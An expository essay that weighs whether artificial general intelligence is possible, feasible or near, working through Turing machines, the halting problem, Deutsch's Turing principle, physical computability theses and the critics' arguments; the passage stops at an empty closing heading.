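# Is strong AI possible, inevitable or near? What the Turing principle shows and what it leaves open

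## What is being claimed: possible, achievable, inevitable or soon?

The Turing principle, proposed in 1985 by the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, holds that the laws of nature permit a single universal computer able to perform any computation that any physical object can perform. Some writers call it the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. A human brain is a physical object, so many people infer that a computer with the right program could do whatever a brain does. Some go further and conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, is bound to arrive, perhaps within a few years.

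That chain of thought runs together several claims that need quite different evidence. In rough order of strength, they are:

1. AGI is logically possible. Its description contains no contradiction.
2. AGI is physically possible. No law of physics forbids it, whatever anyone knows how to build.
3. AGI is feasible. People could build it with resources and knowledge that they could actually obtain.
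4. AGI is inevitable. Someone is certain, or nearly certain, to build it at some time, given conditions that the speaker ought to state.
5. AGI will exist by a given date.

A crewed base on Mars illustrates the differences between these claims. A base whose residents could talk to Earth without any delay is logically possible, but physics rules it out, because a radio signal travels at the speed of light and needs at least three minutes for the crossing. A base without instant communication is physically possible, and was equally possible in 1800, when nobody had a rocket that could leave the Earth. If engineers solved the problems of landing, radiation and food supply, and the cost fell to something a rich country could pay, the base would also be feasible. It might still never exist, because every government might go on preferring to spend the money elsewhere. Astronauts landed on the Moon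 six times between 1969 and 1972, and nobody landed there in the fifty years that followed. Even a proof that people will eventually build the base, provided civilisation lasts, would not establish whether they will do so by 2045 or by 2700.

The last two claims don't fit the ordering as neatly as the others, because something can happen by 2045 without ever having been certain. A forecaster who gives AGI a one-half chance of arriving by some year has not called it inevitable. Still, whatever exists by 2045 was feasible by then, and whatever is feasible breaks no law of physics. The mistakes come from reasoning the other way, from a weaker claim to a stronger one. The Turing principle is a statement about physics, so it enters the argument at the second claim, and getting from there to a date requires further premises about engineering, money and human choices.

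### AGI and strong AI

The definition of AGI above depends only on what work a system can do, not on what, if anything, goes on inside it. The definition is vague in two places. "The full range" excludes a program that only plays chess, but it doesn't specify how many gaps a system may have and still count. "Humans" might mean typical adults or the best specialists in each field. Two people who agree on every fact about a machine can therefore disagree about whether it is an AGI, and so about when AGI arrived.

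Human brains show that physics permits general intelligence in some arrangement of matter. The open question in the second claim is whether physics also permits it in a programmed computer.

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to attack the idea. He used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains how people think. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind, for instance to state and test hypotheses more precisely.

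Searle's main example shows how far apart AGI and strong AI are. Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written a program that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. If told that a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, it could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Searle reports that partisans of strong AI held that a machine running such a program literally understood the story. The program was clearly not an AGI, since it handled only restaurant stories. So one person could believe that strong AI already existed in a very narrow program, while another could expect an AGI that does all human intellectual work without understanding any of it. Many writers use "strong AI" to mean AGI, so readers have to check which claim a writer is making.

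### Turing machines and the universal machine

All of these claims depend on what "computer" means, and the theory behind that word is older than electronic computers. Alan Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from a person working out a number on paper and reduced that activity to its essentials. His imaginary machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. It reads one square at a time and can be in one of a finite number of internal conditions, now usually called states. The current state and the symbol on the current square determine what the machine writes, which way it moves, and which state it goes into next.

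A machine with four states can add two numbers. The one below comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. The number n is written as a row of n + 1 1s, so that zero is written as a single 1, and a blank square counts as 0. For 3 + 4, the tape starts as 1111011111, with the machine in state 1 at the leftmost 1.

| State | If the square has 0 | If the square has 1 |
|---|---|---|
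| 1 | (never happens) | write 0, move right, go to state 2 |
| 2 | write 1, move right, go to state 3 | keep the 1, move right, stay in state 2 |
| 3 | keep the 0, move right, go to state 4 | keep the 1, move left, stay in state 3 |
| 4 | (never happens) | write 0, move right, stop |

State 1 erases the first 1. State 2 moves the machine right to the gap between the two numbers and fills it, which leaves nine 1s in a row. State 3 returns the machine to the left end, and state 4 erases one more 1. The machine stops after twelve steps on a row of eight 1s, the notation for 7. The table contains no reference to numbers or addition, and the people who read the tape supply that meaning.

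A different table gives a different machine. But Turing noticed that a table is itself text, which another machine can read, so each job need not have a machine of its own. He gave a code for writing any table as a string of letters. One of his examples prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, and its first rule is "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right, go to state 2". In the code this becomes DADDCRDAA: DA for state 1, D for a blank, DC for the symbol 0, R for a move to the right, DAA for state 2. Replacing the letters with digits turns that rule into 313325311 and the whole table into a 47-digit number.

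The universal machine takes such a description on its tape, where it also keeps a record of the other machine's tape and state. It finds the rule in the description that fits the latest entry in the record, uses that rule to write the next entry, and repeats. It can add if given the addition table, or do another job if given the table for that job, without any change to its own rules. In *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen compares this to a car that can also fold into a bicycle or an aeroplane. People find such a car absurd but take the same flexibility in a laptop for granted.

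Turing's machines have an endless tape and unlimited time. This idealisation is deliberate, because it stops the definition from excluding a calculation merely for being long. It also means that a computable task may be infeasible in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some computable functions might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. The gap between computable and feasible is another form of the gap between the second and third claims about AGI.

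### The Church–Turing thesis

Turing devised these machines to answer a question in logic. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a routine procedure that would decide whether any given formula of a certain basic logical system is provable in that system. The German name for this problem, *Entscheidungsproblem*, appears in the title of Turing's paper. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing first had to define precisely what a procedure is.

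The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the informal idea that logicians call an effective method. Such a method has a finite number of exact instructions, gives the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, can in principle be carried out by a person with only pencil and paper, and requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can do anything an effective method can do. Long division is an effective method, since a clerk can do it by rote, so the thesis guarantees that a table of rules for it exists, even if nobody has written one out.

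No proof of the thesis is generally accepted. Turing thought that every argument for it ultimately appealed to intuition, though a few later logicians, including Saul Kripke, have maintained that a proof is achievable. The best-known evidence for the thesis is that Alonzo Church, in Princeton, had defined calculability without mentioning machines, and his definition covers exactly the same functions as Turing's.

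The thesis concerns people following rules, and that scope matters more here than how secure the thesis is. Wittgenstein remarked of Turing's machines: "These machines are humans who calculate." No one knows of an effective method for writing good jokes, which would be a list of instructions that a clerk without a sense of humour could follow to a good joke every time. The thesis therefore leaves open whether a machine could write one. It also doesn't cover the weather or a brain, considered as physical objects. Deutsch's principle does, because it replaces the clerk with any finite physical system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy insists that this makes it a completely different claim from Turing's, despite the similar names.

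### A problem that no program can solve

Some functions are not computable. Every program is a finite text, so one can number the programs first, second, third and so on. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that the real numbers cannot all be numbered this way, so there are real numbers whose digits no program generates.

The halting problem is one example. The adding machine stops after twelve steps on 3 + 4, while the machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately never stops. The problem is to find one program that can take any program and its input and always determine correctly whether that program will stop. Running the program and watching isn't enough, because a program that has run for a year may still stop later. A solution would be very useful. For example, it would settle Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a short program that checks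 these numbers one by one and stops at the first exception, so the conjecture is true if that program never stops and false if it does.

No such tester can exist, and the proof is short.

Suppose there is one, and call it H. Given the number of any program and any input, H always finishes, printing 1 if that program halts on that input and 0 if it runs for ever. We can then build a second program, D, which takes a number *n* and uses H to check whether program *n* halts when its input is *n*, its own number. If H prints 1, D goes into an endless loop. If H prints 0, D stops.

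D is also a program, so it has a number, *d*, and we can run D on *d*. If D halts, then H must have printed 0, meaning that D would run for ever. If D runs for ever, then H must have printed 1, meaning that D would halt. H is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that it is never wrong, so H cannot exist.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin Davis formulated the halting problem in the early 1950s, although textbooks usually credit this result to Turing. In 1936 Turing proved a closely related result, that no general process can determine from a machine's number whether the machine will go on printing digits for ever. His proof also works by applying a supposed tester to a machine built from that tester.

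The theorem rules out a single program that is right about every case, but many individual cases are still easy. It gives no reason to think that a human mathematician could do what H cannot. It also applies only to Turing machines, and other kinds of machine can be described without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an accelerating machine, which takes one moment for its first operation, half a moment for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, it completes infinitely many operations in two moments. To test a program, it writes 0 on a chosen square, simulates the program step by step, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program ever halts. After two moments, the square holds the right answer. The machine is purely notional but logically possible, so "non-computable" means out of reach for Turing machines.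 Whether anything in nature can compute more than a Turing machine is a question for physics.

### Who disputes which claim

The main parties to the argument dispute different claims. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that it is computable. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is closely related to the halting result, that no program can reproduce human mathematical understanding. He therefore rejects the second claim for programmed computers, though not for every device that people might build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Searle saying in 1992 that a digital computer can "demonstrably" simulate the operations of the brain, but he disputes that such a simulation is enough to produce a mind. His objection applies to strong AI and doesn't contradict any of the five claims about AGI, as long as AGI is defined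 only by the work done. Jobst Landgrebe, who works on commercial AI systems, and the philosopher Barry Smith object to the third claim. They argue that simulating human intelligence requires an adequate model of it, which nobody can obtain, for mathematical reasons that more money or faster chips would not remove. Forecasters mostly take the first three claims for granted and disagree about the date, sometimes by decades.

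## What does the Turing principle say, and how well supported is it?

Turing wanted to identify the functions that "would naturally be regarded as computable", and he had a clerk's calculations in mind. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed a different test, under which a function is computable if some real physical system could, in principle, compute it. He thought it would be hard to regard a function as "naturally" computable if nothing in nature could compute it.

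This makes computability a matter of physics. On Deutsch's view, people can build calculators and do sums in their heads because the laws of physics happen to allow objects whose behaviour mirrors addition and multiplication. Under other laws, nobody could do those sums, though mathematicians might still define them. There could also have been laws that allowed a device to solve the halting problem. A theory with such laws would be testable, because it would be wrong if the device output "never halts" for a program that later halted on an ordinary computer. The Turing principle is therefore a claim about the laws this universe happens to have, and logic alone can't establish it.

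### Perfect simulation by finite means

The 1985 version depends on an exact definition of simulation. Deutsch treats any physical system as a machine that turns inputs into outputs. The inputs are the ways someone could prepare the system, and the outputs are the possible results of measuring it afterwards. Quantum systems give results only with certain probabilities, so he compares those probabilities rather than single results. A computer perfectly simulates a system if, with a suitable program and labelling of inputs and outputs, every possible experiment gives the same statistics on both.

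A perfect simulation of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one hour would give the output "decayed within the hour" with a probability of exactly one half. It would not have to match the moment a particular atom decays. A program that gave this output with a probability of 0.4999 would be a good approximation but would not meet the definition of a perfect simulation.

Deutsch's principle is that "a universal model computing machine operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". These systems include any object on which people could experiment. The machine is idealised and has unlimited memory, but the laws of physics must permit it in theory.

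The phrase "finite means" replaces any mention of Turing's own machine. A computer that operates by finite means works in steps, each lasting at least some fixed minimum time. In each step only a finite part of the machine moves, the motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and the rule for the motion has a finite description. The minimum duration excludes the accelerating machine described earlier, whose steps shrink towards zero. Deutsch points out that the other conditions rule out a rigid, infinitely long tape, because shifting it would move all of it at once. Each segment would have to pass the motion on to the next.

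Turing machines meet all these conditions, but they would not satisfy the principle in a world of classical physics. A classical pendulum can hang at any angle in a continuous range, so it has as many possible states as there are real numbers. A Turing machine accepts only finite strings of symbols, and there are fewer such strings, and fewer programs, than real numbers. Most of the pendulum's starting positions therefore have no string to represent them. A programmer can approximate the true angle as closely as she likes, as people do when they simulate bridges and aircraft, but the principle requires perfect simulation.

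Nielsen disagrees in *Interesting problems*, where he says Newtonian physics does seem to satisfy the principle. He points to a computer made of colliding billiard balls, which Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described in 1982, and to the common belief that Turing machines can simulate everything in Newtonian physics. The disagreement is mostly about the word "perfectly", which is in Deutsch's formulation but not Nielsen's.

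### How a quantum computer meets the strong form

Classical physics is false, so Deutsch designed a universal machine that obeys quantum theory. It has a finite processor and an endless memory made of two-state elements, which physicists now call qubits. A qubit can be in state 0, state 1, or a superposition, which is a weighted combination of both. Measuring it gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the weights.

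Deutsch's machine can do whatever a universal Turing machine does. It also has eight operations that rotate the state of a single qubit by a fixed angle in different ways. Because that angle is an irrational multiple of π, repeated rotations never lead exactly back to the start, and enough of them come arbitrarily close to any angle. Deutsch shows that programs built from these operations can approximate, as closely as desired, any change that quantum theory allows in an isolated system of any finite number of qubits.

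The last step, from arbitrarily close to perfect, comes from thermodynamics. According to the third law, no finite process can cool an object to absolute zero. Deutsch argues that for the same reason nobody can completely isolate a real object from its surroundings, so every real object is subject to some noise. If the object has a finite-dimensional state space (a finite list of basic states is enough to describe it), then its possible evolutions form a region in a space with finitely many dimensions. The noiseless evolutions lie on the edge of that region, and the ones that can really occur lie strictly inside it.

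A two-dimensional example shows why this helps. If the region is a disc, the evolution to be simulated (the target) is a point inside it. The computer can simulate only some points exactly, but these are so dense that three of them always form a small triangle around the target. Any point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners. So on each run the computer chooses one of the three corresponding programs at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and the statistics over many runs match the target exactly.

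The method needs a random choice whose odds can be any real number. A Turing machine cannot supply this, but the user of a quantum computer can, by preparing a qubit at any angle in a continuous range. The angle determines the qubit's probabilities, so preparing it provides the continuum of values that no finite string could capture. Nobody could check that the angle was exactly right, so the difference between "arbitrarily close" and "perfect" matters for the principle but hardly at all in practice.

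The quantum computer can do some things that no Turing machine can. It produces truly random numbers and pairs of outputs with correlations that, by a theorem of the physicist John Bell, no classical system can reproduce. But Deutsch found that his machine can compute exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine, so it can't solve the halting problem either. The randomness doesn't change this, because the probabilities of the random results are computable, as Deutsch (2008) said in *What is Computation?*.

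### The versions in *The Fabric of Reality*

Penrose, who later became the best-known critic of the idea that computers could match human minds, communicated Deutsch's 1985 paper on the principle to the Royal Society. In the paper, Deutsch thanks him for reading a draft and suggesting many improvements. Deutsch called the idea the "Church–Turing principle" there, and he says in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) that Penrose suggested calling it the Turing principle. Penrose's involvement doesn't show that he believed the principle was true of brains.

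In the sixth chapter of that book, Deutsch develops the principle through four versions. The weakest is that there is an abstract universal computer whose repertoire (everything it can do with the right programs) includes every computation that any physically possible object can perform. He doesn't specify which abstract computer this is, to leave room for quantum computers. This version could be true even if nobody could build the computer. The second version adds that it is possible to build one. Arguments about AGI rely on this version because they need a machine that can be built.

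The last two versions concern virtual reality, by which Deutsch means any situation that gives a user the experience of being in a specified environment. He imagines a machine that stimulates the user's nerves directly. A nerve cell that has just fired cannot fire again for about a millisecond, so the computer has at least that long to work out the next signal. If it needs longer, it slows or stops the user's brain until the signal is ready. A session that felt like five minutes might have taken years. Because the brain can be paused, the computer's speed doesn't matter, only what it can compute given unlimited time and memory.

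The third version is that it is possible to build a virtual-reality generator that can render everything that any other physically possible generator can. This follows from the second version if there can also be a device that produces any sensation a person can have. The fourth version, which Deutsch calls the strongest, is that one generator could render every physically possible environment. The step from the third version is short, because any environment counts as a virtual-reality generator that renders only itself, but it widens the principle a good deal. A sceptic could argue that the second version doesn't apply to a thunderstorm because a thunderstorm isn't computing anything, but the fourth version would still cover it.

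The same chapter contains a proof that no such machine could render most *logically* possible environments. If all the programs for the machine are put in a numbered list, one can describe an environment that behaves differently from program 1 during the first minute, differently from program 2 during the second, and so on. It differs at some point from everything on the list, so no program renders it. Deutsch calls these "Cantgotu" environments, after Cantor, Gödel and Turing. Nearly all logically possible environments are of this type, and if the Turing principle is true, none of them can exist in nature.

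Deutsch also stresses that his subject is what the laws of physics allow, not what human engineers can or will build. He does write that, since it is physically possible to build the universal generator, machines arbitrarily close to it exist somewhere in the multiverse, the set of parallel universes that he believes in because of quantum theory. Many physicists don't share that belief. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that such a machine will be built by any particular date, or at all, in the universe we go on to observe.

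### Has anyone proved it?

In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch wrote that he had proved the universality of computation in the 1980s. In the 1985 paper, he proved only that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, because his machine can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, provided that the third law of thermodynamics holds. He wrote that whether nature obeys the principle "must remain open" until physicists know more about what states the universe can be in and how they change.

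His evidence that real systems meet the finiteness condition came from black holes. If the thermodynamics of black holes is right, a system inside a surface of area *A* can have at most

exp(*Ac*³ / 4ħ*G*)

distinguishable states, where *c* is the speed of light, *G* the gravitational constant and ħ the reduced Planck constant. For a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, large enough to hold a brain, the exponent is about 10⁶⁸. That is an absurdly large number of states, but it is finite, so the 1985 proof would apply to whatever is in the sphere.

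Deutsch gives the principle the same standing as the conservation of energy or the third law of thermodynamics. No single reading can refute the third law, because no thermometer can distinguish absolute zero from a low enough temperature above it. Similarly, no experiment could show that none of the infinitely many programs for a universal computer can simulate a given object. Scientists test such principles indirectly. If a theory passes its own tests but contradicts the principle, they give up the principle. If all the well-tested theories conform to it, the principle is corroborated, a term Deutsch takes from the philosopher Karl Popper for support that falls well short of proof.

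In the 2008 talk, Deutsch still said only that the laws of physics have this universality "to the best of our knowledge". The later word "proved" is fair for a theorem with premises but too strong as a description of nature, because one premise, that the number of states is finite, depends on a theory of gravity and quantum mechanics that physicists have not finished.

Nielsen wrote in 2004 that proving the principle was an open problem. As far as he knew, nobody had settled whether it holds for general relativity or the Standard Model of particle physics, the two leading theories. He regards quantum mechanics as a framework in which physicists write particular theories, not as a complete theory that could itself be checked against the principle. He knew of no seriously proposed theory that violates the principle, and he suggested that physicists might use it as a guide to new theories, as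 they have used the conservation of energy. But the lack of known violations is weaker evidence for the principle when physicists have checked so few theories.

An audience member in 2008 raised a different doubt, that the known laws might be computable only because physicists looked for laws of that sort, much as mathematicians once believed that all functions were continuous. Deutsch answered, "It's not just that we looked for them, we also found them." He said people had also tried other kinds of explanation, such as the intentions of supernatural beings, and had failed.

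That is a good answer to the charge that the success is an accident of history, but a weaker answer to the narrower worry that the world is only approximately computable. Measurements reach only a limited number of decimal places, and some computable law will fit any finite set of them. It is therefore hard to tell from the record of physics whether the world is exactly computable or only computable to a very good approximation. The difference matters for the perfect form of the principle, but much less for getting a computer to do a brain's work, since brains cope with a good deal of noise.

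### Modest and bold theses

Others besides Deutsch extended Turing's idea from clerks to physical things. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, analysed what idealised machines can compute, and Deutsch cites his work for the notion of finite means. The physicist Stephen Wolfram published his own version early in 1985, a few months before Deutsch's paper. He claimed that ordinary universal computers, equivalent to Turing's machine, are as powerful as any system that could physically exist, and so "can simulate any physical system".

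These claims differ in scope. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) calls a thesis modest if it covers only physical systems that compute, and says that a Turing machine can compute any function that such a system computes. A bold thesis covers all physical systems, whether or not they compute. The philosophers Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, class Gandy's version as modest and those of Wolfram and Deutsch as bold. The distinction disappears if every physical process is a computation. The philosopher of physics Itamar Pitowsky took that view, writing that one may conceive of the planets as performing computations in their orbits, but Piccinini thinks that the planets move without computing.

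Piccinini defends the modest thesis and rejects the bold one for the reason the pendulum illustrated. If the world is continuous, most physical quantities have values that no program can generate, so nobody can enter them into a Turing machine. Deutsch faced the same obstacle in 1985, and he changed the machine but still required perfect simulation. Copeland and Shagrir's bold thesis instead keeps Turing's machine and requires only that it can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

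Addition shows why the looser requirement works. A program can add two uncomputable numbers to any accuracy, given enough digits of each, and in this sense addition is computable. This holds even though no finite input could state either number in full and their sum is in general uncomputable. To get the sum right to ten decimal places, for example, the program needs only about eleven places of each number.

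An argument for AGI that begins "the brain is a physical object" needs a bold thesis, which has less support than the modest one. The modest thesis applies to the brain only if the brain is a computing system, which is part of what the critics dispute. But the argument needs only part of the bold thesis, namely that computers can approximately simulate one kind of warm, noisy object over a human lifetime. It could still hold even if computers can't simulate the inside of a black hole.

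### Candidate counterexamples

Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether any of these theses is true. The best-known possible counterexamples all need infinitely precise real numbers, unlimited size or unlimited time.

The wave equation, which describes how sound and light spread, is one case that requires exact real numbers. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the equation can turn a starting condition that a program can compute to any accuracy into a later state that no program can compute. Copeland and Shagrir call this a well-known exception, since the known laws mostly lead from computable states to computable states. Pitowsky was not worried by it, arguing that the required starting condition is so complex that we can hardly expect it to arise naturally, and that physicists never get beyond a few decimal places anyway. Copeland and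 Shagrir reply that the condition could still occur in another possible world with the same equation, so the form of the law doesn't guarantee computability.

The threat is small for finite systems. In the wave equation, the medium is continuous at every scale, but air consists of molecules. Deutsch's black-hole argument also implies that any bounded region has only finitely many distinguishable states. A quantity can be non-computable only if its digits never end, and a real sound wave doesn't have that endless detail.

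Some materials have a spectral gap, a definite jump between their lowest energy level and the next, while in others the levels continue without a break, and this affects how the material behaves. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf showed that no algorithm can always determine whether a material has a gap from a description of how its neighbouring particles interact. Their proof constructs materials in which the presence of a gap depends on whether a given Turing machine halts. These materials are infinite, highly artificial two-dimensional lattices, but the result also bears on finite samples. A sample may switch from gapless to gapped as it grows, and no algorithm can work out in general at what size this happens.

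A computer can still simulate any particular sample. For a fixed number of particles, the energy levels follow from a finite table of numbers, and a program can calculate them to any desired accuracy. But no program can answer the question for all sizes at once. Copeland and Shagrir therefore count the result against a third thesis, which they call super-bold. On this thesis, a program can answer every question about how physical systems behave, including questions about the unlimited future, such as whether the solar system will stay stable for ever.

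A machine can simulate a process without being able to predict whether it will ever reach a certain result. For example, a universal Turing machine can follow any program step by step, although no program can decide in every case whether the steps will end. Similarly, a computer might reproduce everything a person thinks over eighty years, even if no algorithm could determine whether an immortal version of that person would ever think of a certain theorem.

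In 1990 Cristopher Moore described how a small object could hold the endless memory of a Turing machine. A particle bounces between mirrors inside a square, and its exact position encodes the machine's whole tape. But errors in the position double with every round. To know the position to within half the width of the square after *k* rounds, an observer has to know the starting position to within 2^−(*k*+1) of that width. For a hundred rounds in a square one metre wide, that is about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus.

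Randomness is a more ordinary difficulty. Alonzo Church showed in 1940 that no program can generate an infinite, truly random sequence. If some physical system could produce random digits forever, no Turing machine could reproduce its output, and Copeland and Shagrir accept that the bold thesis would then be false. The 1985 principle avoids this objection because it requires a simulation only to match the system's statistics, and the quantum computer can produce random results itself. Deutsch notes that an ordinary computer with a physical source of random numbers can also match any required probabilities as closely as desired. A simulated brain would need to match the right probabilities, but it would not need to reproduce the particular chance events of one person's life.

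The most elaborate proposal uses a black hole to get endless time. General relativity allows space-times, named after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, in which one traveller's whole endless future lies within the past of an event that another traveller reaches in a finite time. Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, work out a case with a slowly rotating black hole. A computer orbits the hole for ever, running a program, and sends a signal to an observer who has fallen into the hole if the program halts. The observer reaches the hole's inner horizon after a finite time by his own clock, and by then any signal the computer ever sends will have reached him. If none has arrived, he knows that the program never halts. The simplest kind of black hole, with neither rotation nor electric charge, would not work, because the observer would be destroyed at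 its centre before a late enough signal could reach him.

Etesi and Németi respond to the obvious objections. The hole shifts incoming light to ever higher energies, so a computer that transmitted continuously would burn the observer up, but theirs sends at most one short message. On tidal forces, they cite a calculation that an object crossing the inner horizon of a hole of ten million solar masses is stretched by no more than one part in 10⁵⁵.

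If such a device worked, it would refute the claim that Turing machines can match every physical system. The Turing principle in its 1997 wording might survive, because it doesn't specify what the universal computer is made of, so that computer could include a black hole. But the device is far from a finite system. The orbiting computer needs unlimited memory as well as unlimited time, and Copeland and Shagrir report the objection that this takes unlimited matter and energy. Etesi and Németi claim only that classical general relativity permits the device. Their model leaves out quantum effects, which they concede could stop the device from working. The observer has to time signals ever more precisely, perhaps beyond the shortest physically meaningful interval. Black holes are also generally thought to evaporate. If the hole disappears after a finite time, an observer who has received no signal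 has learned only that the program did not halt before then.

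## Does the Turing principle imply that a computer could think?

A brain is small, warm and mortal, so machines that need endless time or infinitely precise numbers have little bearing on what it does. Anyone who accepts the Turing principle at least for objects of that kind can argue for AGI as follows:

1. The laws of physics allow a universal computer that, with the right program, can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
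2. A human brain is a finite physical system that obeys those laws.
3. A computer that reproduces a brain's input and output has general intelligence.
4. So some program would give a universal computer general intelligence.

By the first two premises, there is a program that simulates the brain of Ana, a schoolteacher. Its inputs are numbers that stand for the signals from her senses, and its outputs are numbers that stand for the signals to her muscles. For any input, each possible output has very nearly the same probability as it would have in Ana. If engineers connected a computer running this program to a robot body or a simulated world, it would explain fractions, plan a holiday and learn Portuguese about as well as she does. By the third premise, that is general intelligence. The argument is valid, since nobody can consistently accept all three premises and reject the conclusion.

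The third premise is nearly true by definition, because AGI means a system that can do certain work, and the simulation can do Ana's. If the definition also requires the work of the best surgeons and composers, the computer can simulate several brains. Speed is a harder problem, because the Turing principle sets no limit on how long a simulation takes. The computer might need a thousand years to produce Ana's next sentence. If a machine that slow would not be an AGI, the argument needs another premise about speed, which the Turing principle does not support.

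### Deutsch's version

Deutsch made the argument himself in "Creative blocks", an essay for the magazine Aeon that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argued that sixty years of research had made no progress toward AGI, and that nobody in 2012 was better at programming one than Turing would have been. He still wrote that AGI "must be possible", because of the universality of computation.

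Deutsch needs universality because he wants a conclusion about programs. *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post on the essay, points out more simply that if the brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too. But a brain grown in a laboratory would satisfy that claim even if no program could think.

The word "must" in Deutsch's essay refers to possibility, not timing. He described one camp that insisted AGI was impossible and another that insisted it was imminent, and judged that "both were mistaken". Readers quote this passage in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. He thought the missing ingredient was a philosophical understanding of how people create new explanations.

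Deutsch also went further than the four-line argument. He held that a running AGI program would be a person, that depriving it of its computer would be murder or at least false imprisonment, and that it would be racist to deny it personhood for containing no carbon. These claims don't follow from the fact that a program can do Ana's work. If it could do the work without experiencing anything, it is much less clear that switching it off would wrong anyone.

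### What it means that a program exists

The conclusion is that a suitable program exists, just as a combination that opens a locked safe exists. The owner of a safe with a 200-digit combination can be certain that the combination exists and still never open the safe. There are far more possible programs than 200-digit combinations. The number of possible one-megabyte files has about 2.4 million digits, and a brain simulation might need a much larger file.

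The argument does describe one kind of program that would work, a simulation built from the laws of physics and the state of a particular brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) object in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that to write this simulation at the level of quantum mechanics, someone would have to specify the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the expression for their energy, which determines how they change over time. The brain also exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so the model would have to include those too. Nobody has such a model or could measure the starting conditions.

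They conclude that the argument from the Turing principle does not count against their thesis that AGI is impossible. But they also write that they "do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". Their position therefore does not rule out the program's existence, and the dispute is still over whether AGI is feasible. To answer them, someone would have to show that a much coarser description of the brain would be enough, or that people can find an intelligent program without describing a brain.

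Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one of many possible courses of events, and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. This seems too much to require of the simulation. The program in the first premise responds to any input, including situations that Ana never met, so it is more than a recording of her life. It would be bad at predicting wars and stock prices, but so is Ana, and nobody thinks this means she lacks general intelligence.

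### The Church–Turing fallacy

Some writers have tried to draw a stronger conclusion, that the mind *is* a computation, from a weaker premise, the Church–Turing thesis. Pigliucci (2013) complains that defenders of this view often invoke the thesis as though it amounted to a mathematical proof. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines the mistake in detail and credits Copeland with the name "Church–Turing fallacy". The fallacy is to suppose that, because the brain is a mechanism and the Church–Turing thesis is true, the mind must be a computation, or at least something a Turing machine can simulate.

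The thesis only covers rule-following, so anyone who applies it to the brain first has to show, on other grounds, that the brain's activity is a calculation of that sort. One of Piccinini's examples comes from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a digital computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute "any rule-governed input–output function". The halting problem is a counterexample. The rule "answer 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't" is exact, but no computer can follow it in every case.

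The argument for AGI does not contain this fallacy, because its first premise is about physical objects and its conclusion is not that brains compute. Piccinini gives the stomach as an example of a mechanism that performs no computations. A program could still simulate how a stomach digests a sandwich, and could likewise simulate a brain that worked by some process other than computation.

Someone might try to reach the stronger conclusion from the physical principle. Piccinini grants that a bold thesis, one that covers all physical systems, would imply that the functions from a brain's inputs to its outputs are computable, but he calls this a Pyrrhic victory. Psychologists took up the idea of computation to explain what distinguishes minds from other things, and a thesis that applies equally to brains, stomachs and planets can't do that. He thinks only empirical research on the brain can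 settle whether it computes. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a theory of how people think, but not for someone who only wants to know whether a computer could do the same work.

His doubts about approximation are more relevant to the argument for AGI. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a simulation soon diverges from the real system. If Ana's brain is chaotic, her simulation might order tea when she orders coffee. But Ana herself might have ordered tea if one of her nerve cells had fired a moment later, and she would have been no less intelligent. The simulation only has to behave as a brain like hers could have behaved.

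Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, use Piccinini's diagnosis in a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. They note that computer scientists probably favour the computational view of the mind partly because of the Church–Turing thesis, and that the thesis doesn't support it. In its place they list three claims that someone could dispute separately:

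- The relevant workings of the brain are computable in principle.
- Hardware that could physically exist can run the simulation with a manageable amount of resources.
- The simulation preserves whatever functional organisation mental states depend on.

The argument for AGI relies on the Turing principle only for computability in principle. The claim about hardware concerns feasibility, and an AGI could exist even if the claim about functional organisation were false. Strong AI, however, requires that claim to be true and also requires mental states to depend on functional organisation.

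### What strong AI needs

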